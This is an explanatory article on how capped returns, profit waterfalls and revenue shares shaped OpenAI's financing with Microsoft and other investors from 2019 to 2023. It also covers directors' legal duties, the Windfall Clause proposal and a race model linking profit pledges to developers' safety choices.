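# Capped returns and undisclosed revenue-sharing in frontier AI partnerships

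## How return caps and revenue shares work

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, need far more money than technology startups usually raise, much of it for computing power. Two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also written a public mission into their corporate charters. If that mission is supposed to come before profit, it matters whom the company pays, how much, and for how long. Return caps and revenue shares are two kinds of contract terms that govern these payments, and OpenAI has used both.

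OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft has committed billions of dollars to OpenAI since 2019 and held roughly 27 percent of its for-profit business in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic and supply it with computing. They are projected to hold a combined stake of about 28.4 percent after Anthropic's stock-market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Microsoft, Amazon and Google are strategic investors, meaning they gain both from their shares and from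 other dealings with the developer, such as selling it computing or using its technology.

### Shares, caps and the waterfall

An ordinary share is a proportional stake in a company, with no upper limit on how much it can return. Someone who holds 1 percent of the shares receives 1 percent of whatever the company pays out to its shareholders, for as long as they hold them.

A return cap is a contractual limit on the total money an investor can take out of a company, often stated as a multiple of the investment. The waterfall is the order in which the contract distributes profits to holders. In a capped company that a nonprofit controls, the residual is what remains for the nonprofit after every capped holder has reached its cap.

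Startups used waterfalls long before OpenAI did. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss), a law-review article on companies that build a public mission into their structure, describes the usual version, in which investors hold preferred shares that entitle them to a fixed sum, typically their original investment, before founders and employees receive anything. If the company sells for a high price, the investors instead convert to ordinary shares and take a proportional part of the proceeds. This gives them some protection if the company does badly without limiting their gains if it does well. Venture funds depend on unlimited gains because most startups fail and a few enormous successes have to cover the losses. Capping returns was almost unheard of among startups when OpenAI (2019) limited its first-round investors to 100 times their investment.

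An investor that puts in $10 million under a 100-times cap can receive at most $1 billion. Suppose, for simplicity, that it is the only capped holder and is paid first. If the company pays out $300 million over its life, the investor receives all of it, 30 times its investment, and the nonprofit receives nothing. If the company pays out $5 billion, the investor receives $1 billion and the nonprofit receives $4 billion. If it pays out $100 billion, the investor still receives $1 billion and the nonprofit receives $99 billion.

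The cap does not guarantee that the investor will receive $1 billion, or even get back its $10 million. A cap of this kind also has no end date. An investor who has received $999 million after forty years still has a claim to the last $1 million, so how long the claim lasts depends entirely on how fast the profits come.

The nonprofit's position also depends on the sum of all investors' caps in dollars. If a second investor puts in $2 billion under a cap of 10 times, it can take out $20 billion, even though its multiple looks much stricter than the first investor's. The nonprofit's residual then begins only after the company has paid the two investors $21 billion. An outsider who knows one multiple cannot work out the sum of the caps, and OpenAI negotiated its caps investor by investor.

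### Revenue shares

A revenue share is a payment to a partner of a fixed percentage of a company's sales. The percentage applies to sales before costs are subtracted, so the company owes the payment even in a year of losses, when a share of profit would be worth nothing.

A company with $10 billion in sales and $15 billion in costs loses $5 billion, so its shareholders, capped or uncapped, have no profit to divide. Under a 20 percent revenue share, it still owes its partner $2 billion, which increases the loss to $7 billion. If the company has no savings, it must borrow that $2 billion or raise it from investors, so some of the money new investors put in can go to the partner.

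In a profitable year, the revenue share reduces the profit that the waterfall divides. If the same company later has $50 billion in sales and $35 billion in costs, it has $15 billion in profit before the revenue share. After it pays the partner $10 billion, $5 billion is left for the waterfall. A nonprofit that is paid after capped investors therefore waits longer, even though the caps haven't changed.

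### The pressures they create

A cap limits how much an investor can gain from success, and it affects the investor more as their returns approach the limit. If the holder of the $10 million stake expects to receive $200 million in total, the cap changes nothing, and the holder wants growth as much as an ordinary shareholder would. Once the holder has received the full $1 billion, it gains nothing from further growth.

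An investor whose expected return is just below the cap has good reason to prefer caution. If it expects $950 million, it can gain at most another $50 million from an ambitious plan, but it may lose several hundred million if the plan fails. Weiss compares such an investor to lenders and others with fixed claims, and points out that its caution may extend to safety work, because if a safety feature costs money now and might raise the company's value later, the capped investor bears part of the cost and gets little of the later gain. Whether a cap makes an investor friendlier to the mission therefore depends on the size of the cap and on what the investor expects the company to be worth.

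A company owes a revenue share from its first sale. If a product costs 85 cents to provide for every dollar it brings in, a 20 percent share turns a 15-cent profit into a 5-cent loss, and the company has to raise the price, cut the cost or drop the product. Any extra expense, including safety testing, must also fit into the remaining 80 cents.

The partner earns more whenever the developer's revenue rises, even if the developer is selling at a loss. If the developer cuts its prices below cost and its revenue doubles, the partner's payments double too. These payments can grow without limit unless the contract ends them on a set date, at a specified event or after a fixed total.

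Microsoft has held rights to both a capped return and a share of revenue from OpenAI. If revenue-share payments to such a partner do not count toward the cap, the cap limits only part of what the partner receives. The cap also does not cover what a strategic investor earns by selling computing to the developer or by building products on its models.

### What the directors must do

Caps and revenue shares are contracts. The directors who approve them have legal duties that differ between a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation.

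A nonprofit has no shareholders, but a controlling nonprofit holds power over a for-profit company, usually by choosing its board. OpenAI's nonprofit, called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025, appoints every director of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time. US tax law forbids a charity to enrich insiders, so no part of its net earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual (IRS, *Inurement/private benefit*). Investors in a structure like OpenAI's therefore hold claims on the for-profit company, and the charity keeps its own income for its purpose.

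The nonprofit's directors must serve that purpose and act with loyalty and care. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI about its restructuring, describes their duties as owed to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. The directors may still pay investors, even generously, if they reasonably judge that the money advances the mission. Ordinary members of the public generally cannot sue over such a judgment. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the state attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity."

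A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance that benefit, shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. It does not specify how much weight to give each, and it does not require a cap on shareholders' returns. OpenAI's for-profit business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, and Anthropic is one too.

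A public benefit corporation differs most from an ordinary corporation when someone offers to buy it. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Gadinis argued that Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse. Delaware's Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026) that the duty to get shareholders the best price does not bind them in that way. The difference is smaller outside a sale. Weiss notes that directors of an ordinary corporation may already spend money on safety if they can plausibly justify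 it as good for shareholders in the long run.

Giving directors more discretion makes their decisions harder to challenge. The statute treats directors as having met their duties if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that nobody with ordinary good sense would accept. In *Drakes Landing*, two lenders to MPower, a student-finance company, offered it urgent funding on terms that would raise their combined stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, which the company never held. The objectors who sued argued that the directors had done no balancing at all, but Cook dismissed the case because their complaint contained no facts to support that claim.

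Under the Delaware Code, only shareholders can sue the directors to enforce the balance, so the intended beneficiaries have no claim of their own. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. For a listed company worth $1 trillion, the threshold is therefore $2 million rather than $20 billion. The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but the law does not require it to publish the report. OpenAI agreed with California to publish one every year. Neither obligation covers the company's contracts with its investors.

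OpenAI's charter makes an exception to the balancing rule for safety and security. Under its agreement with California, the for-profit's directors may consider only the mission when deciding these issues, not shareholders' financial interests. They must still balance interests when deciding what to pay an investor or partner, unless the payment raises a safety or security issue. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the for-profit's board, so their duties depend on which board is meeting. OpenAI has agreed to train them every year on which duties apply to each board.

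Anthropic has no controlling nonprofit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that public benefit status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. The company therefore created a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in it. The trust generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed to sell shares to the public. The trust's shares carry no right to the company's profits.

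## 2019: OpenAI announces capped returns

OpenAI relied on donations and discounted computing in its early years. Amazon supplied it with $50 million worth of computing for $10 million, according to a 2016 slide deck that GeekWire found in court records. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, then negotiated a donation of another $50 million worth of computing from Microsoft.

These arrangements soon became too small for OpenAI's needs. In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2, and Microsoft turned it down because of the cost. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) reported that Elon Musk, a co-founder and the biggest early donor, reduced his support in early 2018 and left the board. Researchers were expensive too. OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016.

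### What OpenAI announced in March

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company it had created to raise money from investors. OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing, staff and supercomputers, and it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise so much and still serve its mission. The same day, Sutskever wrote on Reddit that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge without a massive increase in computing, according to TechCrunch.

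OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a company in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners hold financial claims. The nonprofit was the general partner. Investors and employees were the limited partners, and all their returns were capped. Anything the company earned beyond those caps belonged to the nonprofit.

The only figure OpenAI published was the cap for first-round investors, 100 times their investment, which it called "commensurate with the risks in front of us." It said it would negotiate every other cap "in advance on a per-limited partner basis." OpenAI expected the multiples to fall in later rounds but did not promise this. It also set no limit on how much money it could raise under caps and did not commit to publishing later ones. The public therefore did not know the sum of the caps.

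The announcement gave more detail about safeguards. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake, and the paperwork began with a notice in a large purple box. No more than a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at once. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, explicitly including decisions about payouts.

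These rules addressed who would decide on payouts, but outsiders could not easily check them. OpenAI listed its eight directors without identifying those who held stakes. One director was LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors. OpenAI also wrote that it might update its implementation of the arrangement "as the world changes."

### Whether 100 times was too high

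Critics immediately doubted that such a high cap would restrain anyone. Vice described the caps as "extremely modest." TechCrunch reported concern that the structure was "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have achieved many of the same goals while still allowing huge returns.

OpenAI answered that its first investors were taking an unusual risk and that, if it did build AGI, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe them. According to *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026), Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm put in $50 million, said the investment was twice as large as any initial check he had written in 40 years. Khosla sent his own investors a letter apologizing for how foolhardy the deal looked.

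The cap would matter only if OpenAI became valuable enough for investors to reach it. If the first investors bought in when the company was worth about $3 billion, their stakes would reach 100 times their cost when it was worth $300 billion. Khosla's account implies a lower threshold. He told Lazarus that he invested at a valuation of $1 billion, which gave him 5 percent. That stake would reach his $5 billion cap when the company was worth $100 billion.

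Both thresholds are calculated without dilution, which shrinks an early investor's percentage as a company issues new stakes to later investors and employees. If dilution had cut Khosla's 5 percent to 2.5 percent, OpenAI would have had to be worth $200 billion before he reached his cap.

In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*. An undiluted 5 percent stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at that price, more than eight times Khosla's original cap. His stake would have stayed under $5 billion only if dilution had shrunk it below 0.6 percent. These figures only estimate the effect of the 2019 terms, because OpenAI had by then replaced its capped claims with ordinary shares. The valuation also didn't guarantee investors a payout of that size, and the company was still losing about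 $14 billion a year. Still, the cap that critics thought too high to matter could have cost the first investors a great deal within seven years. Legal scholars later disputed whether caps restrain investors whose returns are still far below them.

OpenAI wrote the announced multiple into at least one contract. The Next Web describes a court exhibit that lists a $20 million investment by the University of Michigan with a target redemption amount of $2 billion, exactly 100 times the investment. The target redemption amount was the total that OpenAI's agreements allowed a holder to receive before its claim ended, so $2 billion was the most the university could have received under the old terms. The Next Web mistakenly treats it as the current value of Michigan's stake.

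### Microsoft's $1 billion

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, learned about the capped structure over dinner with Altman in late 2018. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, he testified that he had never seen one and found it "surprising and interesting," GeekWire reported. In June 2019 Scott and Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, asked their board to approve a $1 billion investment. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead in AI and that Microsoft was struggling to catch up.

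OpenAI (2019) announced the investment on July 22 and said Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider, help it develop supercomputers, and be its preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI said it preferred to license such technology because building a product would have changed its focus. It wrote that the economic gains from AGI should be widely shared, but it did not mention Microsoft's return or any cap on it.

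When Kahn asked about the cap, OpenAI declined to disclose it but told him that Microsoft was not part of the first round, which implied that the 100-times figure did not apply to Microsoft. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, said that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake and had not used its right to a seat on the nonprofit's board.

Microsoft's cap was 20 times its investment, or $20 billion, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers quoted in Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*. The lawyers wrote that OpenAI left this figure out of its announcement at Microsoft's request. They had an interest in making the deal look bad, but a Microsoft document supports the multiple. GeekWire reported that in January 2023 Microsoft's president projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion, before a 20 percent annual increase that would start in 2025.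 Twenty times the first $1 billion plus six times the other $12 billion is exactly $92 billion.

The filing also describes a $500 billion cap, which Heath's column presents as the limit on Microsoft's first investment. The figure comes from Altman's 2018 pitch to Scott, in which Altman said that any returns beyond $500 billion would go to the nonprofit, so he was probably describing a limit on all investors combined. OpenAI did not publicly announce a combined limit in March 2019.

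In an email eight days before the announcement, Hood wrote that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic." According to GeekWire, she also noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure, its cloud computing business, than from its capped return. Kahn had noticed a smaller benefit to Microsoft's cloud business, since OpenAI could spend part of Microsoft's $1 billion there.

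An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 also gave Microsoft approval rights over major decisions, including mergers, changes to OpenAI's structure and distributions to partners. These decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the capital, and Microsoft's share was 85 percent. The directors without stakes still had to vote on payouts, as OpenAI had announced in March, but Microsoft could now block them. A Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval.

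The 85 percent figure also allows a rough estimate of the total caps in 2019. If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85 percent of the capital, everyone else had contributed about $176 million. At a cap of 100 times their investment, those investors could receive $17.6 billion, less than Microsoft's $20 billion despite their higher multiple. Together, the caps came to about $38 billion, plus whatever OpenAI had promised its employees, before the nonprofit received its residual.

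### The multiples after 2019

OpenAI's cap of 100 times the investment applied only to the first round, though people often describe it as applying to every investor. In 2021 Altman said the cap was in "single digits now," apparently referring to new investments, since the earlier investors already had their contracts.

The terms of Microsoft's next investment match his remark and OpenAI's stated expectation that the multiples would fall. In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, with returns capped at six times the investment, according to the filing that Heath quotes. This could still add up to $12 billion to what investors could take before the nonprofit. Neither company announced the investment at the time, and Microsoft disclosed it in January 2023.

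### The Windfall Clause, a published formula

In the same year that OpenAI introduced its caps, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed another way to share the profits from advanced AI. Under this proposal, from researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of any profits so large that a company could earn them only through a fundamental breakthrough in AI.

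Their formula resembles an income tax, but its bands depend on how a company's annual profit compares with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit within this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when they assume gross world product is $268 trillion. The company donates nothing on its first $268 billion of profit, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is about $488 billion, slightly under a tenth of the year's profit.

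A company might accept this because it would probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the expected cost in 2019 at about $649 million for a company with a 1 percent chance of reaching such profits by 2060. They compared this with the $447 million that the largest corporate donor gave in 2015, although their estimate covers all future years rather than just one. They also argued that directors could legally make the pledge, because American courts judge a corporate donation by its expected cost when the company committed to it.

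The proposal aimed, among other things, to make it easy to tell whether a company had met its obligation. Anyone who knows gross world product and a company's profit can calculate what the company owes. An outsider making the same calculation for OpenAI's nonprofit in 2019 would have needed every investor's and employee's contract. Disputes would still be possible under the formula because, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, a company could use accounting methods to make its profit look smaller. They also accept that taxing such profits might be better overall, but argue that a pledge needs only the companies' agreement and could distribute money across borders.

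The published formula was much less demanding than OpenAI's caps. Under the 2060 assumptions, a company could earn $268 billion every year and donate nothing. Under OpenAI's 2019 caps, the nonprofit would have received all further payouts once investors had collected about $38 billion and employees had reached their own caps. But OpenAI could raise the $38 billion total by signing new contracts, and the public would not know.

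### Whether such a pledge makes developers safer

O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with sharing wealth. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether a pledge would also reduce the pressure on competing developers to neglect safety. They built on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's mathematical model of an AI race.

In the model, each company has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. Enmity measures how much companies dislike losing to a rival. At 0 they do not mind, and at 1 they consider it as bad as a disaster.

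When companies know each other's capabilities, the winner chooses a safety level equal to its capability lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, for example, safety is 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster. If the leader were more cautious, its closest rival would overtake it.

Now suppose that all the companies pledge half of the prize to good causes and consider those donations only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. Losing is less bad, because whoever wins, half of the prize goes to causes the loser mostly approves of. Enmity effectively falls from 0.8 to about 0.44, and the winner's safety rises to 0.45, so the chance of disaster falls to 55 percent. On the model's scale, where winning without a disaster or a pledge is worth 1, the winner's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41 and a loser's from 0.05 to about 0.23. The winner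 is better off despite giving away half of the prize, because it is much more likely to avoid a disaster.

Bova and colleagues found that when no company has a clear lead, a well-designed pledge could in theory maximize safety and still make every company better off. Companies had more reason to join when the race was more dangerous, and they rarely wanted to withdraw after learning their rivals' capabilities.

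These results depend on strong assumptions. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor joins, and the companies must trust the winner to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such large profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They also assume that no company can earn the windfall without risking a disaster, and that a disaster harms all of them equally.

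OpenAI's caps limited returns at one developer, and its rivals had promised nothing in exchange. This did not meet the condition that every competitor joins, so the model gives no reason to expect that the caps made the race safer. In its March 2019 announcement, OpenAI made a separate commitment to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize. It was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if its investors then received reduced payouts or none.

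## 2023: Microsoft's investment and a cap that grew each year

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion, bringing its total to $13 billion. The deal became official on January 23, according to *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023). Microsoft had been preparing it since before ChatGPT existed. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in an internal email in April 2022 that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computers' operating system in the 1980s, and Microsoft went on to dominate that market.

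The new terms put Microsoft among the first to receive OpenAI's profits and capped its return at $92 billion, with the cap rising 20 percent a year from 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft did not publish these terms. Outsiders learned about them from documents that reporters saw in 2023 and from evidence in Musk's lawsuit. The lawsuit went to trial in 2026 and ended when the judge dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

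### The order of payment

If OpenAI had distributed profits under the 2023 terms, the waterfall would have worked like this:

1. The "first close partners" would get back the money they had invested. Fortune reported this step in January 2023 from documents it had seen.
2. Microsoft would receive 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion. This also comes from Fortune's documents.
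3. Microsoft's share would then fall to 49 percent, with another 49 percent for other investors and 2 percent for the nonprofit. Semafor reported this split in the same month.
4. Each holder's payments would stop at its cap. Fortune reported Microsoft's cap of $92 billion in 2023. The 2026 court record confirmed it and added the nonprofit's figure and the total for all holders.
5. The nonprofit would receive the residual. OpenAI had announced this principle in 2019, and an expert witness described how it worked under the 2023 terms at the 2026 trial.

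Fortune could not identify the first close partners but suggested they were Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation, or later investors. A trial exhibit suggests they were the 2019 investors. According to Particle.news' *Court Filing Shows Michigan’s Early $20 Million OpenAI Bet*, the exhibit put the University of Michigan and other early backers ahead of Microsoft in any payout. Fortune reported that the first close partners' priority covered only the money they had invested. For Michigan, that was $20 million, far less than the $2 billion it could eventually receive.

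To recover $13 billion from 75 percent of profits, Microsoft needed OpenAI to distribute about $17.3 billion. OpenAI was far from making that much. Its projected loss for 2022 was more than $508 million, according to Fortune's documents, and it was forecasting $1 billion in revenue for 2024. Even if OpenAI had kept all of that revenue as profit and paid it out, Microsoft would have received at most $750 million, less than 6 percent of its investment. After Microsoft recovered its money, its share would have fallen to 49 percent, and OpenAI would have had to distribute another $161 billion before Microsoft reached its cap.

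OpenAI did not have to make any distributions. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), signed that April, governed a holding company whose members included OpenAI employees. It opens with a notice that the company "may never make a profit" and can reinvest all of its cash flow without any obligation to members.

Holders could get money sooner by selling their claims. Under the Aestas agreement, OpenAI could organize sales in which it set the price and decided who could buy and sell. The buyer generally took over the economic terms of the seller's claim. If a claim was capped at $10 million, a buyer who paid $1 million for it could receive up to 10 times that amount, but a buyer who paid $5 million could receive only up to twice the purchase price. Such sales changed who would receive the money without changing how much had to go to capped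 holders before the nonprofit received its residual.

### What each holder could receive

Microsoft's target redemption amount of $92 billion was the cap on its returns before any increases, although news reports in 2026 variously described it as a goal, a projection and an expected return.

The court figures come mainly from *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). The total for all holders was about $275 billion.

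| Holder | Contribution | Target redemption amount | Multiple | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $13 billion | $92 billion | About 7 | 33% |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | Intellectual property with a stated value of $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 100 | 2% |
| University of Michigan | $20 million | $2 billion | 100 | Under 1% |
| Other holders | Not public | About $175 billion | Varied | 64% |

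Business Insider reported Michigan's figure from a court exhibit, and it matches the first-round cap in OpenAI's 2019 announcement. Pignolet wrote in The Detroit News that the university had invested before Microsoft did in 2019, so the first-round cap should have applied to its investment.

Almost two-thirds of the total belonged to holders other than Microsoft and the nonprofit. Fortune reported that venture investors then buying shares from employees could receive up to $150 billion, which would account for most of that amount.

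In 2019 the investors' caps totaled roughly $38 billion, not counting employees. By 2023 holders could take about seven times as much before the nonprofit received its residual. Microsoft's new $10 billion investment alone added $60 billion, because its return was capped at six times the amount invested.

### Whether the nonprofit got a fair share

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk as an expert on nonprofits. He said a charity may bring in investors but must make sure that the value it creates does not enrich others while leaving the charity short of funds. He pointed out that the nonprofit's target was only about 2.2 percent of the total and that Microsoft's was 15 times as large. He asked whether Microsoft's contribution had really been 15 times as important, and suggested that if it had, perhaps the project should have gone ahead without the nonprofit.

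The nonprofit had better terms than Microsoft relative to the stated value of its contribution. Its multiple equaled that of the first investors and was about 14 times Microsoft's. Microsoft had put in about 214 times the stated value of the nonprofit's contribution, for a target only 15 times as large as the nonprofit's.

That comparison depends on the $60.8 million valuation of the nonprofit's intellectual property. At $500 million, the same multiple would have given the nonprofit a target of $50 billion, so a charity benefits little from a high multiple if the contract undervalues its contribution.

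The 2.2 percent figure also leaves out the residual, which could have been far larger than the nonprofit's target. Before any annual increases, the nonprofit's position would have depended on how much OpenAI paid out over its life:

| Total paid to all holders | Nonprofit's target plus residual | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $6 billion | 2% |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | 46% |
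| $1 trillion | $731 billion | 73% |

The nonprofit would have received most of the money only if OpenAI paid out more than about $538 billion. Short of that enormous success, it would have done poorly, even in many outcomes where Microsoft and the venture investors made very large profits. Schizer also testified that the annual increase in the cap would shrink the residual, which weakens the best argument for the terms. OpenAI called three experts to rebut him, Local News Matters reported.

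### How the annual increase worked

From 2025, the part of a cap that OpenAI had not yet paid would rise by 20 percent a year until the holder received it in full. If OpenAI had paid Microsoft nothing, Microsoft's cap after *n* increases would have been:

$92 billion × 1.2ⁿ

The first increase would have raised the cap to $110.4 billion, and the fourth to about $191 billion, more than double the original. The memo to Microsoft's board also mentioned additional adjustments for inflation. With inflation at 3 percent a year, and if the two adjustments compounded, the cap would have been about $215 billion after four years.

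The increase mattered to the nonprofit because it was entitled only to what was left after the other holders reached their caps. Suppose the value available to holders was $400 billion when the caps totaled $275 billion, and that this value then grew by 10 percent a year while OpenAI paid nothing out. If the increase applied to every holder's cap, the nonprofit's share would have disappeared within five years.

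| Increases so far | Microsoft's cap | All caps | Value available | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $92 billion | $275 billion | $400 billion | $125 billion |
| 1 | $110 billion | $330 billion | $440 billion | $110 billion |
| 2 | $132 billion | $396 billion | $484 billion | $88 billion |
| 3 | $159 billion | $475 billion | $532 billion | $57 billion |
| 4 | $191 billion | $570 billion | $586 billion | $15 billion |
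| 5 | $229 billion | $684 billion | $644 billion | None |

In the first year, the caps rise by $55 billion and the company's value by $40 billion, so the residual falls by $15 billion. A company worth much more than its total caps could grow somewhat more slowly than 20 percent and still add to the residual for a while. But if its growth stayed below 20 percent, the caps would eventually exceed its value.

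OpenAI could have slowed the cap's growth by paying holders, but keeping the total at $275 billion would have required paying them $55 billion a year, including $18.4 billion to Microsoft. An unpaid cap grew like a debt at 20 percent interest, but OpenAI had no deadline for paying it.

OpenAI's valuation grew much faster than the caps would have, nearly tripling from $300 billion in early 2025 to $852 billion in March 2026. OpenAI had exchanged its capped claims for ordinary shares by then, but at that valuation the 2023 caps would have left a residual of $577 billion without any increases. The increases for 2025 and 2026 would have moved $121 billion of that to capped holders, leaving $456 billion. These figures leave out caps on money that OpenAI raised after 2023, and they treat the valuation as if OpenAI could pay it out in cash.

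### Microsoft's case for the terms

At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo called the $92 billion "not bad" and noted that the increases would more than double it in under four years. Nadella replied that Molo should also write down "zero" or "negative," because Microsoft could have lost its money. He testified that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk," according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

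The possibility of losing everything justifies a high maximum. If Microsoft would receive either the full $92 billion or nothing, it would have needed at least a 14 percent chance of success to expect its $13 billion back. If success took ten years and Microsoft could have earned 10 percent a year elsewhere, it would have needed a chance of about 37 percent to match that return.

Nadella also argued that Microsoft had risked more than $13 billion. It spent additional money on computing for OpenAI, a decision he called a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. Its own AI teams got less computing than they wanted, and Microsoft came to depend on another company for its most important AI technology.

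His claim that nobody else was willing to sponsor OpenAI fits the $1 billion investment in 2019 better than the $10 billion in 2023. By January 2023, venture investors were buying shares from OpenAI's employees. But some investors stayed away because of the company's complicated structure, and Microsoft was already preparing to invest in April 2022, before ChatGPT's success. The cap was six times the investment for the later money, compared with 20 times in 2019, which is consistent with a smaller risk.

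Delay explains better than risk alone why the cap had to keep rising. A return of seven times the investment works out to about 22 percent a year over ten years, but only 10 percent a year over twenty. Since OpenAI could reinvest its profits for as long as it liked, an investor had reason to ask for compensation for waiting. But the inflation adjustment already protected the cap's purchasing power, and the 20 percent increase went far beyond that.

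Microsoft could also gain in ways that did not depend on its capped return. The 2023 agreement gave it exclusive rights to commercialize OpenAI's technology, and it separately received a share of OpenAI's revenue. It could place 20 engineers at OpenAI during the first three years, which Nadella acknowledged would make one in ten engineers there a Microsoft employee. These rights reduced the risk he described, because Microsoft could benefit even if OpenAI never distributed a profit.

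### What the public knew in 2023

On January 11, 2023, before the investment was official, Fortune reported the first two steps of the waterfall and Microsoft's $92 billion cap. It also revealed that Microsoft had invested $2 billion after 2019 without an announcement. An OpenAI spokeswoman declined to comment, and Microsoft did not respond.

Later in 2023, The Information and The Economist reported that OpenAI's caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. A September 2023 Economist article, reposted on another site as *Smart money* (2025), reported that OpenAI had loosened its cap to attract investors and now based it on an annual rate of return. OpenAI would not confirm the maximum rate, but told the magazine that investors should think of their money as closer to a "donation."

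OpenAI did not discuss the change publicly, but a reader of all these reports could have worked out in 2023 that Microsoft's cap might reach about $191 billion by 2028. Calculating when the nonprofit would receive its residual also required the $275 billion total, which did not emerge until the trial.

### The terms against the 2019 announcement

Microsoft's cap started at about seven times its investment, far below the first round's 100 times, as OpenAI had led the public to expect. But the cap was set to rise every year, and if Microsoft had received nothing in the meantime, the cap would have passed 100 times its investment with the fifteenth increase, in 2039.

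OpenAI had never announced that caps could rise after investors had put in their money. The Economist described the increase as a rule change that applied to the original cap of 100 times the investment. On that account, four increases would have raised the first investors' cap to 207 times their money, and Michigan's maximum from $2 billion to more than $4 billion. OpenAI had written in 2019 that it might update how it implemented the arrangement, but anyone relying on the announcement would have thought 100 times was the limit.

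The nonprofit kept its right to everything above the caps. In 2019, OpenAI had presented the caps as a first step toward ensuring that most of the value it created would benefit everyone. That value included more than money, so payouts to the nonprofit are only a partial test of that goal. Under the 2023 terms, the nonprofit would have received most of the payouts only after they passed $538 billion. Four annual increases would have raised that threshold to about $1.1 trillion if OpenAI had paid nothing before then.

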